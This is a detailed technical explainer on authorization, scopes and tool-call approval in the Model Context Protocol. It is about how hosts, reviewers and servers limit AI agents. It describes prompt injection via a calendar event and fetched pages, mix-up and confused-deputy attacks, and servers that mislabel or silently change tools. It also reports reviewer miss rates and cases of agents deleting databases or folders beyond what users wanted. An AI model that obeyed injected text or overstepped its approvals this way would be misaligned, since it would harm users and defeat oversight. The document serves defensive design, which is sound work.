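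A client deals with many authorization servers over time, and an attacker who runs one of them may trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. PKCE does not prevent this attack, called a mix-up attack, because the client would send its PKCE secret along with the code. To prevent it, the client records the expected issuer before opening the browser and compares it with the issuer named in the reply's `iss` field. If the two differ, the client must not redeem the code.

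However, including `iss` is only recommended ("SHOULD") for authorization servers. If a server neither includes the field nor advertises support for it, the client skips the check and has no protection against a mix-up. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a later revision.

The last check is whether the token was issued for the server that receives it. The client names the MCP server in a `resource` parameter, both when it asks for consent and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. An authorization server that supports this parameter issues a token for that MCP server alone. A token's intended recipient is called its audience, and every MCP server must reject tokens with a different audience.

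If a company used one authorization server for all its internal tools and its tokens had no particular audience, an attacker who took over the canteen menu server could collect employees' tokens and use them at the finance server. Audience binding prevents this only if the authorization server marks each token with its intended server and the finance server checks that mark. Clients must send the parameter naming the intended server even to authorization servers that ignore it, so seeing it in a request doesn't show that tokens are bound. A more reliable test is to send the finance server a token issued for another server and check whether it returns 401.

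The finance server often needs data from other services, such as the company's bank. It must not forward the employee's token to them and must obtain a separate token for each. A forwarded token would let requests bypass limits that the finance server applies, and the bank's logs could list the wrong party as the source of those requests.

The client then repeats its first request with the token in the header.

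### Access without a consent page

MCP makes authorization optional, and a server that requires no token can't use one to limit an agent.

Local servers usually get their credentials differently. The host starts the server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, or stdio. Under the specification, stdio servers should take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings and stored values available to a program when it starts. A developer might put a GitHub key there once, and the server can then do everything the key permits until someone cancels it. MCP shows no page listing those permissions, which add to the rights the server already has through the developer's account.

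Even when a server uses the full procedure, the authorization server interacts with the user only "if necessary", and MCP lets the authorization server determine when that is. It may rely on consent the user gave earlier, or on a decision a company's administrators have already made for all employees.

Remembered consent can also cover an application the user has never heard of. Security Best Practices describes this risk for an MCP server that passes requests on to another company's service. The MCP server identifies itself to that service with the same ID for every client. After the employee has consented once, the service stores a cookie in her browser and skips its consent page the next time. An attacker can then register a client with the MCP server and send her a link. If she follows it, the service recognises the cookie, and the MCP server sends its own authorization code to the attacker.

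The confused deputy problem occurs when a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of the wrong party. To prevent this, an MCP server that connects to another service must show a separate consent page for each new client before contacting that service. The page must include the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address.

### How a client chooses its first scopes

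If the 401 response lists scopes, as in the finance example, the client should request those. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope in the `scopes_supported` field of the server's own document, or leave scopes out of the request if that field is missing too. The rule exists because general-purpose clients have too little information about any particular server to determine which permissions matter.

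The permissions a client requests depend on how carefully the server's developer wrote the list. In MCP, `scopes_supported` is meant to hold the minimum for basic use, but Security Best Practices names publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. When a server does this, a client that follows the rules will ask for permissions such as deleting files before the agent needs them. Broad scopes such as `files:*` have a similar effect, because the user consents once to everything the scope covers and the server has no reason to ask again. The guidance also warns that users turn down consent pages with too many items, although a user in a hurry may be just as likely to accept them all.

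Clients also make mistakes when requesting scopes. A bug report cited in the GitLab issue *MCP Server OAuth flow scope error has regressed on GitLab.com* describes Claude Code requesting every scope that the authorization server lists. An authorization server may serve many products, so its list can be much longer than the MCP server's. The authorization server can still issue a token with fewer scopes than the client requested, and MCP servers should accept such tokens.

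### Step-up authorization

An agent that starts with few permissions will sooner or later need another. Suppose an agent connects to a document server with only `files:read`, and the user asks it to correct a date in a contract. The server refuses the edit:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

Code 403 means the server recognised the token, but the token does not permit the request. The client then asks for a new token that covers both the scopes it has already requested and the one the server named. If the user consents, the client retries the edit. In MCP, this process is called step-up authorization, and clients should limit the number of retries.

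Here is how the token grows if the user gives the agent two more tasks and agrees each time:

| Task | Scope the server requires | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Find the contract (the start) | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Correct a date in it | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Send a link to a client | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` |
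| Clear out old drafts | `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share`, `files:delete` |

The next morning, the user asks for a summary of a document from an outside source. The task needs only `files:read`, but the token still permits the agent to share and delete files. If the model follows instructions in the document to do either, the server will accept the calls. The host may stop them first, depending on how it approves individual calls.

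Each of the three requests was reasonable for its task. The authorization server may show the user the whole set of permissions each time or only the new item, so the user may never have seen all four together. The rule also builds the union from the scopes that the client previously requested, even those it did not receive. If the user had refused `files:share` but the authorization server had granted the rest, a client following the rule literally would ask for `files:share` again when it needed `files:delete`. Security Best Practices advises clients to remember recent refusals, but only to avoid repeating the same failed request.

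### What removes a scope

MCP has a procedure for adding scopes but none for giving them up at the end of a task. Access tokens expire, and authorization servers should keep them short-lived. But an authorization server may issue a refresh token that lets the client get new access tokens without involving the user. In ordinary OAuth practice, the new token has the same scopes unless the client asks for fewer. An agent with a refresh token therefore keeps its accumulated permissions, although expiry still limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token.

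This is partly deliberate. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents refresh tokens and the rule about preserving scopes as support for tasks that continue long after the user has left. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through an overnight job might not be able to finish it. But the same arrangement lets a permission granted for a ten-minute task last for months.

OWASP's *MCP02:2025* (2025), guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, calls the gradual build-up of permissions "scope creep". It recommends setting expiry dates for permissions, repeating checks for recurring tasks, and regularly reviewing what each agent holds. The Model Context Protocol recommends that MCP servers log each increase, with the scopes requested and those granted, which would make these reviews easier.

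A host could limit access further by discarding the token after each task and starting again from `files:read`. This would be allowed because the union rule is a "SHOULD". But the user would have to consent more often, and people who see the same consent page every day tend to stop reading it. Discarding the token is probably not worthwhile for `files:write`, which an agent may need hourly, but it may well be for `files:delete`.

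A scope also doesn't show whether the user is still present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database using an `admin:write` scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the deletion goes ahead. The OAuth standard RFC 9470 lets a server require a more recent sign-in, but MCP has not adopted it.

WorkOS uses the term step-up *authentication* for a demand to check that the user is present, and warns against confusing it with MCP's step-up *authorization*. A client that responded to this demand by asking for more scopes would increase the agent's authority when it should be checking for the user. WorkOS sells products for this kind of check, but its description of the gap matches the specification.

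### The loop that WunderGraph met

The union rule is recent. WunderGraph's Cosmo, a platform for combining a company's data interfaces, includes an MCP server on which each tool can require its own scopes. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes what happened when WunderGraph tested the server with the example client from MCP's official TypeScript software kit.

The client connected with `employees:read` and called a tool that lists employees. It then tried a tool that updates an employee's mood, and the server responded that this required `employees:write`. The client opened the browser and requested only that scope, so the new token allowed writing but not reading. The next request that needed `employees:read` failed, and the client replaced the write permission with the read permission. This cycle repeated endlessly, opening the browser each time.

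The immediate cause was a line of code that overwrote the stored scopes instead of adding to them. Soormally traced the confusion further back, to the rules then in force, under which the server was supposed to repeat the client's existing scopes in each refusal. A client could then safely treat the server's list as complete. But under RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for these refusals, the list should contain the scopes needed to access the requested resource. MCP's own security guidance also called for servers to ask for precise scopes. WunderGraph's server had followed RFC 6750 and the security guidance, but the client had treated the server's list as complete.

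Soormally proposed that servers name only the scopes an operation needs, that clients keep track of the rest, and that the specification make clear that the server's list applies only to the current request. The July 2026 revision includes all three changes. Until clients began keeping track of scopes, WunderGraph offered a setting that made its server repeat the existing ones.

The new rule fixes the loop by having clients accumulate permissions. A client that follows it will hold both read and write permission until something removes one, whereas the faulty client, though unusable, never held both at the same time.

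Support for step-up was patchy in the first half of 2026. A user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor displayed the error but gave no way to grant the missing permission during a session. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT apps differed from the specification on how to handle missing permissions. As of April, most clients, including Claude Code, could not yet obtain a broader token after a 403, according to WunderGraph's documentation.

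One workaround in that documentation is to request every scope when the client first connects. This makes the tools work, but it gives up the main benefit of step-up, because the agent holds its widest permissions from the start. Anyone who relies on narrow initial scopes should check that the host can widen them, because if it can't, the server's operator will be under pressure to grant everything at once.

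### Clients that act on their own behalf

Unlike in the earlier examples, nobody is there to approve scopes when a job checks the day's expense claims at 2 a.m. The job can use OAuth's client credentials method, in which the client proves its own identity, usually with a secret or a key, and receives a token in its own name.

When a server refuses a call for lack of scope, a client acting for a user should attempt step-up authorization, while a client acting on its own behalf may either attempt it or give up. If a client acting on its own behalf tries, the authorization server grants or denies the request according to its settings and doesn't need to prompt anyone.

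Suppose the night job holds `claims:read` and the finance server rejects a call that needs `claims:approve`. If an administrator has already allowed that client to have both scopes, it can request the second and receive it within seconds. The job's current token therefore doesn't show everything it can do without further approval, which depends on all the scopes the authorization server will issue to it. An operator who wants a person involved has to keep `claims:approve` out of that set or configure the client to stop and report the rejected call.

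### Tool lists that depend on the token

A server may list different tools depending on the credential sent with the request, so a token with broader scopes can give an agent new tools. In the Model Context Protocol's example, a server lists only the tools that the token's scopes permit.

The document server might show `read_file` and `edit_file` to every client, but show `move_file` and `publish_file` only to clients with the `files:write` scope. If the user consents to `files:write` so that the agent can correct a date, the next list the host fetches will include two more tools, one of which can put a document on the public web. The consent page may have mentioned only permission to change files, and the server's developer decided which tools that permission covers.

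An administrator who reviews the server with a read-only token will not see those tools either. To review the server properly, the administrator needs a tool list fetched with the broadest-scoped token the agent could obtain, or a statement from the server's developer of which tools each scope unlocks.

Hiding tools helps because a model is unlikely to attempt an action it has never seen described. It also limits step-up, because the agent cannot trigger a request for more scopes by calling a tool missing from its list. WunderGraph controls listing tools separately from calling them. According to its *Scope Enforcement*, a request to its server has to pass every check that applies to it, first for the connection, then for the kind of request, and then for the individual tool. An agent may therefore have permission to list tools but not to call any of them.

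### What scopes do not limit

A scope is a name, and the server's code determines what it permits. `files:write` does not specify which files, just as `claims:write` sets no maximum amount. MCP requires servers to validate the input to their tools and apply proper access controls. Security Best Practices lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks as a mistake. A client cannot tell whether a server makes those checks.

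The specification allows a server to work out the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the finance server could accept `claims:write` for claims up to £500 and require `claims:write-large` above that. The claim for the £42.50 train ticket would go through, while a claim for a £4,000 flight would produce a 403 and a new consent page. But once the user had agreed to the second scope, it would cover the next expensive flight too, unless the authorization server let it expire.

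OWASP suggests putting the limit in the scope itself, as in `repo:write:branch=feature/*`, which would confine an agent to certain branches of a software project. Soormally's *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* describes another approach, in which Cosmo derives a tool's required scopes from the data fields the tool uses. This reduces the risk that a developer adds a salary field to a harmless-looking tool and forgets to restrict it. These scopes control which kinds of data a tool can use, so a limit on payment amounts would need a separate check.

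The meaning of a scope can also change after the user has agreed to it. If the document server's developer extends `files:write` to cover publishing, every existing token with that scope will also allow publishing, without the user seeing a new consent page. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists such silent changes as a common mistake, but the protocol has no message that would reveal one.

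### Roots and the limits on folders

MCP once had a feature called Roots, which let a client tell a server which folders or files to work in. Roots did not enforce that limit, though a user who opened one project in a code editor might reasonably have assumed that a file server could reach nothing else on the computer.

Roots never guaranteed that, because it only gave servers guidance they did not have to follow (Van Gent, 2026, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*). Few clients and servers used the feature, and it also revealed to servers something about how the user's files were organised. The July 2026 revision deprecated Roots, with the usual twelve-month minimum before removal.

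The recommended replacements include tool parameters, web-style addresses for individual files, and the server's own configuration. These differ in who sets the limit. If the folder is a tool parameter, the model sets it on each call and can change it on the next. A folder in the server's configuration stays the same until someone edits it, but it limits access only if the server's code checks every path against it.

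An organisation that relied on Roots to keep an agent inside one project should therefore enforce that limit somewhere neither the model nor the server controls. It can run the server under an operating system account that has access to only one folder, or in a container that exposes only that folder. The server then cannot open other files even if its code is faulty or malicious.

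## Deciding which tool calls need a person

A token with `claims:write` covers every expense claim, so the host has to decide whether a particular claim goes ahead. Model Context Protocol's chapter on tools recommends that hosts let a person deny any call, show which tools the model can use, and signal when it uses one. It also recommends displaying the input values before sending them, so that the user can notice any confidential data. The chapter doesn't require hosts to do any of this in a particular way.

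All of these are "SHOULD" clauses, so a host can conform to MCP without ever asking a person for approval. The chapter recommends confirmation prompts for "operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another, without defining which are sensitive. It also leaves hosts to decide how long an approval lasts and which later calls it covers.

### Approval settings in current hosts

The table compares Claude Code, VS Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its sources are Anthropic's guide to permission modes, VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

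| Setting | Examples | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Manual mode in Claude Code, Manual permissions in VS Code | One call, with the values shown |
| Always allow a tool | A saved rule in Claude Code or VS Code | Every later call to that tool, whatever the values |
| Trust a server | A wildcard rule in Claude Code, a checkbox in VS Code | Every tool from that server |
| Review by a model | Auto mode in Claude Code, Assisted permissions in VS Code, Auto-review in Codex | Whatever a second model judges acceptable |
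| Allow everything | `bypassPermissions` in Claude Code, Allow all in VS Code, Full Access in Codex | Nearly every call |

The default setting matters because many people will keep it. VS Code starts in Manual, but sessions in a separate working copy of a project always run with Allow all. Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on files and network access, and asks the user before letting the agent exceed those limits. Claude Code used to start in Manual. Since August 2026 Anthropic has moved it to auto mode, first on individual and team plans and then, in current versions, for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Claude Code users who keep the default therefore approve few calls themselves.

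Scripted runs of Claude Code still start in Manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it. This limits what an attacker gains by editing `.mcp.json` to add a server to an automated run, although a local server's launch command will have run before any of its tool calls can be denied.

### Rules about input values

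"Always allow" is a crude setting for a tool like `submit_claim`, because the amount claimed matters more than which tool is called. Hosts tend to offer finer choices for their own built-in actions than for MCP tools. In VS Code, for example, a user can approve one command prefix, one website or one folder, for the session or permanently. For an MCP server, the user can approve individual tools or the whole server.

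Claude Code has the same gap. It checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, so a narrow permission can't override a broad ban. A rule for a built-in tool can match part of the input. For example, `Bash(git log *)` allows `git log` commands. In a settings file, a rule for an MCP tool can name only the server or the tool. If the rule also specifies an input value, Claude Code skips it and lists it in a dialog when an interactive session starts, according to Anthropic's page on permission rules. Someone who adds a rule against claims in foreign currencies and then runs the agent from a script may never learn that the rule has no effect.

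Claude Code accepts deny rules with input values on the command line, but they match text, so they can't check whether an amount is above £500. For that, a company needs a hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs before each call and that can refuse the call, force a prompt or let it pass. Server developers can also add a label, `requiresUserInteraction`, that makes Claude Code prompt the user in auto mode even if an allow rule covers the tool. The label is Anthropic's own, so other hosts may ignore it.

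Rules that match the text of shell commands are easy to get around, because a differently spelled command or a script can run the same program. VS Code describes its terminal rules as a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Rules that ban a whole tool are harder to get around. According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line tool enforces them even when the user has chosen to allow everything.

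### Tool annotations

A host that wants to ask about some tools and not others needs to know what each one does. Tool annotations are optional statements about this that a server sends along with a tool's description. Apart from a display title, MCP defines four:

| Annotation | What it states | Value if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the prompt if true |
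| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check its output for untrusted content |

The default for each annotation is its worst-case value. The `submit_claim` entry shown earlier has no annotations, so a host that applies the defaults will treat it as potentially destructive. Many servers send no annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers.

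An MCP server writes the annotations for its own tools, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When MCP's developers discussed the original proposal, Spahr-Summers said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client would use an untrusted flag. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. As a compromise, the developers called each annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and left each client to decide which servers to trust.

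The March post reports that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. A user who adds a server may therefore also be accepting its claims about which of its tools are harmless. If the host lets the agent add servers, the agent can add an unknown one, and the host can then skip the approval prompt because that server says its tool is harmless.

A dishonest server gains nothing by marking its own tool destructive, so a host can safely trust any hint that adds an approval prompt. The danger is in trusting hints that remove one. For example, Codex always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if the server has also marked it read-only.

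In March 2026 no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The maintainers named GitHub's read-only mode as the closest feature in production, and about 17% of users had turned it on.

### The lethal trifecta

Even accurate annotations describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools. The software developer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Prompt injection works because models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's. If an agent has all three capabilities, an attacker who controls a single piece of text it reads may be able to make the agent find private data and send it out.

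In one demonstration, researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had an MCP server for reading the calendar and a separate tool for running code on the computer. The maintainers regard the code tool as the decisive part of the attack, and it would have been just as dangerous if it had come with the host. In their view, MCP contributes by making it easy for people to combine tools from several servers in one session.

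Approving servers one by one can miss this. Suppose the employee's assistant can already read her receipts, and she adds a server that fetches web pages. Its developer has honestly marked the fetch tool as read-only. But the tool brings strangers' text into the session, and it can also send data out, because the agent can put anything it has read into the web address it requests. The new server supplies two of the three capabilities, and the finance server supplies the third. Neither server looks alarming on its own, and the employee never sees a prompt about using them together.

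VS Code lets users approve a tool call, which controls what leaves the session, and separately approve its result, which controls what enters. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that applies to the whole set of tools. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs an action that an attacker must not be able to trigger, and the agent avoids mixing the two. Blue actions can include payments and deletions, so the scheme covers more than data theft. Every tool has to be labeled, and Kellogg used a language model to label his, which numbered about 200.

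A host could also tighten its rules partway through a session. Once the agent has read something untrusted, the host would require a person's approval for any tool that can send data. MCP's current annotations give the host only some of the information it needs to do this, since none marks a tool as reading private data.

### How closely people read prompts

All of these schemes end by prompting the user, which gives no protection if the user approves without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. These rates are weaker evidence of careless approval than they seem, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated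 reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. By subtraction, both allowed the remaining 110.

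People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the gap may be smaller in real work. But it would have to be much smaller for routine prompts to look like a reliable safeguard.

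Whether users reject a request seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent is about to do and appears once, whereas users see dozens of permission requests a day. Users can also comment on a plan's quality, so some of those rejections have nothing to do with safety.

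Prompts can make things worse when people look for ways to stop them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of its active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many such rules are extremely broad. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any program it can write. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff traffic. They also found one settings file that always let the agent launch a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

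### Review by a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by using a second model to review the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's rules first, but ignores any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Reading files and editing them inside the project mostly needs no review. Nearly everything else, including calls to MCP tools that no rule covers, goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent gets a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

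The reviewer receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. Without this information, the reviewer can't always tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether a search returned that job or the agent guessed. By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer also receives relevant tool outputs, according to the company's documentation.

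Anthropic's first results for auto mode came from its own staff's use. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users are now expected to name the specific danger, such as which branch the agent may overwrite, and an approval normally covers one action.

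Later tests involved outside organizations. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against several models. No attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks bypassed, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance and could show little about what auto mode adds.

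In Codex, the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 inside its sandbox with no review. The other 720 would all have needed a person's approval in manual mode, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

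On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at stealing data or running remote code. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and it does not review what happens inside the sandbox. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who reads every approval prompt may lose protection by switching to auto mode.

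A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". Claude Code's reviewer applies them, but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so they can be lost when the host shortens a long conversation. A deny rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

### ConLeash and approvals with boundaries

A reviewer of this kind checks whether an action looks dangerous. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking instead whether the action goes beyond what the user has already approved. It presents ConLeash, software that runs between the host and its servers and gives each call four labels: where the data comes from (*lᵢ*), where it goes (*lₒ*), whether it is sensitive (*τ*), and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting (*E*).

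ConLeash stores each approval in the same form. A new call *φ* goes ahead without a prompt only if it fits inside an approved boundary *φ′* on all four counts:

*φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)*

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer. Permission to read and write includes permission to read. If no approval covers the call, or the closest rules conflict, ConLeash asks the user and offers a few boundaries, some broader than others.

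Suppose a developer asks an agent to review some source code. It reads `main.py`, and she chooses the option that allows it to read the rest of that folder. The agent then makes two more calls with the same file-reading tool, one for another source file and one for `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps password data:

| Label | Her approval | `utils.py` | `/etc/shadow` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | This folder | A file in this folder | Elsewhere on the computer |
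| Destination | The model's context | The model's context | The model's context |
| Sensitivity | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
| Effect | Read | Read | Read |
| Outcome | | Runs | Asks her |

If she had chosen "always allow" for the tool, both calls would have run. A call involving a folder of keys inside the same project may have exactly the same four labels as the call she approved. In that case, ConLeash relies on the path she approved, such as `/project/src/*`.

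Users can also write rules in plain language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and no approval overrides them. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as it moves, so the rule still applies if the agent compresses a confidential file and tries to email the archive.

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 scripted sessions, which a model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of 3,538 calls and caught all 1,440 that exceeded an approved boundary. It did less well with users' absolute rules. In sessions that used several servers and broke such a rule, it blocked the violation in 73.9% of cases. Some rules need distinctions it can't express, such as which email domains are internal.

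They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 calls, and counted 291 that crossed a boundary. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six (2.1%), and "always allow" caught none. These results show how often an agent goes beyond an earlier approval in ordinary work, but not how much harm each method would prevent, because the researchers labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary and "always allow" can't catch anything by design. In one session, an agent working on project A deleted a folder belonging to project B, and auto mode treated this as a routine local file operation.

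In a study with 16 people, 13 said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants chose lasting approvals in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but each lasting approval with ConLeash had a boundary. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

The main weakness is that a language model assigns the labels. If it labels a password file as harmless, the checks that follow will give the wrong result, even though their logic is exact. Labelling also took 4.69 seconds per call, which isn't included in the paper's headline overhead figure of 8.2 milliseconds for the checks. Caching could remove much of the delay. ConLeash also assumes that servers aren't malicious, so it doesn't replace a careful decision about which ones to add.

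### Confirmation that the server requests

The finance server knows things that the host doesn't, such as that a £4,000 claim is unusual for this employee. With elicitation, it can pause a call and ask. Before July 2026, the server did this by opening a request of its own to the client in the middle of handling the call. The current method, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, works like this:

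1. The client calls `submit_claim` for £4,000.
2. The server does not submit the claim. It returns an `InputRequiredResult` with a question for the user and, if it needs one, a `requestState`, a string that only the server can interpret.
3. The host shows the question and collects the answer. It must make clear which server is asking and let the user decline or cancel, under Model Context Protocol's rules for elicitation.
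4. The client sends the call again under a new ID, with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. The server checks both and submits the claim.

Because `requestState` passes through the client, someone could alter or reuse it. If it affects what the server permits, the server must protect it against tampering. The server should also tie it to the user, a short expiry time and the details of the original call. Otherwise someone might use a confirmation for £42.50 to approve a £4,000 payment. These checks don't stop someone from reusing a confirmation before it expires, so a server that makes payments also has to record which confirmations it has accepted.

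The server still can't be sure that a person answered, because the reply comes from the host. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server must not send the question and has to either refuse the call or proceed without an answer. Codex users can set their host to reject such questions automatically, which fails safely if the server treats a missing answer as a refusal.

Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the host collects the answer itself, and the server must not ask for passwords or other sensitive information. In URL mode, the user opens a web page, and the host must show the page's domain. A server that needs better evidence of the user's consent can use URL mode to have her sign in on its own site. The sign-in is weaker evidence if the agent also controls a browser in which she is already signed in.

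### Sandboxes or richer labels

The maintainers' March post describes two groups of MCP users. Developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprises want more annotations than MCP has.

The evidence on fatigue supports the developers, and a sandbox works as well on the hundredth action as on the first. OpenAI's figures suggest that it can also remove most of the prompts. In its own set-up, OpenAI requires Codex to run inside the sandbox, allows connections to expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But a sandbox on the employee's laptop won't stop the agent from sending a wrong claim to the finance server, because she wants the agent to reach that server. VS Code's sandbox covers only terminal commands, so other tools still depend on the approval settings.

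Labels are more useful to enterprises, which often run both the host and the servers and so have reason to trust the labels. A company could then enforce a rule such as "no open-world tools in a session that has read private data". The March post listed five proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI proposed one, on trust and sensitivity, after both found gaps while running MCP in production. Others would mark tools that handle secrets or return unsafe output.

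Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of one proposal because he couldn't see what a client would do differently after reading the new labels. The maintainers now ask that question about every proposal. They also ask whether a label is useful only when it is true. If so, they want access controls or the software that runs the tools to provide the guarantee, since a label can't enforce anything. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic is working through the proposals, which had grown to six by the time MCP published the group's charter. It is also considering separate labels for a tool's results, which would let a server mark one email as untrusted without marking the whole mailbox. The group can only recommend changes to the specification.

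## Handling tools that change after approval

The finance server's tools can change after the employee approves the server. Model Context Protocol allows a server's tool list to change, and the server's developer can reword a tool's description or add an input without anyone's consent. The employee's "always allow" for `submit_claim` still applies after these changes if the host stored it under the tool's name.

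Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one version. Just over half had changed their description, packages or web address, and among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication. Kraishan's figures leave out changes to the tools themselves because the registry does not record tool definitions.

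Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Most were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

### One change, from the server to the model

Suppose the host fetches the finance server's tool list at 10:00. The reply includes `ttlMs: 300000`, so the client may treat the list as fresh for five minutes. At 10:01 the developer adds an optional `payee_account` field to `submit_claim`, which allows a claim to be paid into an account other than the employee's own.

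| Stage | What happens | How the host could ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The server may announce that its list has changed | Suspend the server's tools until someone has reviewed the change |
| Fetch | The client gets the new list, at once after a notice or otherwise when it next needs the list after 10:05 | Compare the list with the approved copy and show the difference |
| Context | The host gives the new definition to the model | Leave the tool out, or keep using the old definition, until someone agrees |
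| Call | The model fills in `payee_account` | Ignore any earlier "always allow" and show the values |

The best time to ask for approval again is when the host fetches the changed tool description, because the host then has both versions and the model has not yet read the new one. Asking when the model calls the tool can still stop a payment to the wrong account, but by then the new description may already have influenced what the model does with other tools.

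Servers don't have to support notices, but those that do should send them to clients that have opened a `subscriptions/listen` stream and asked for tool changes, and only to those clients. In *SEP-2549*, the proposal that introduced list lifetimes, McCaffrey (2026) explains that many clients and servers had trouble keeping such streams open. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a notice makes the cached list stale immediately. Without one, the client checks the list's age when it next needs the list.

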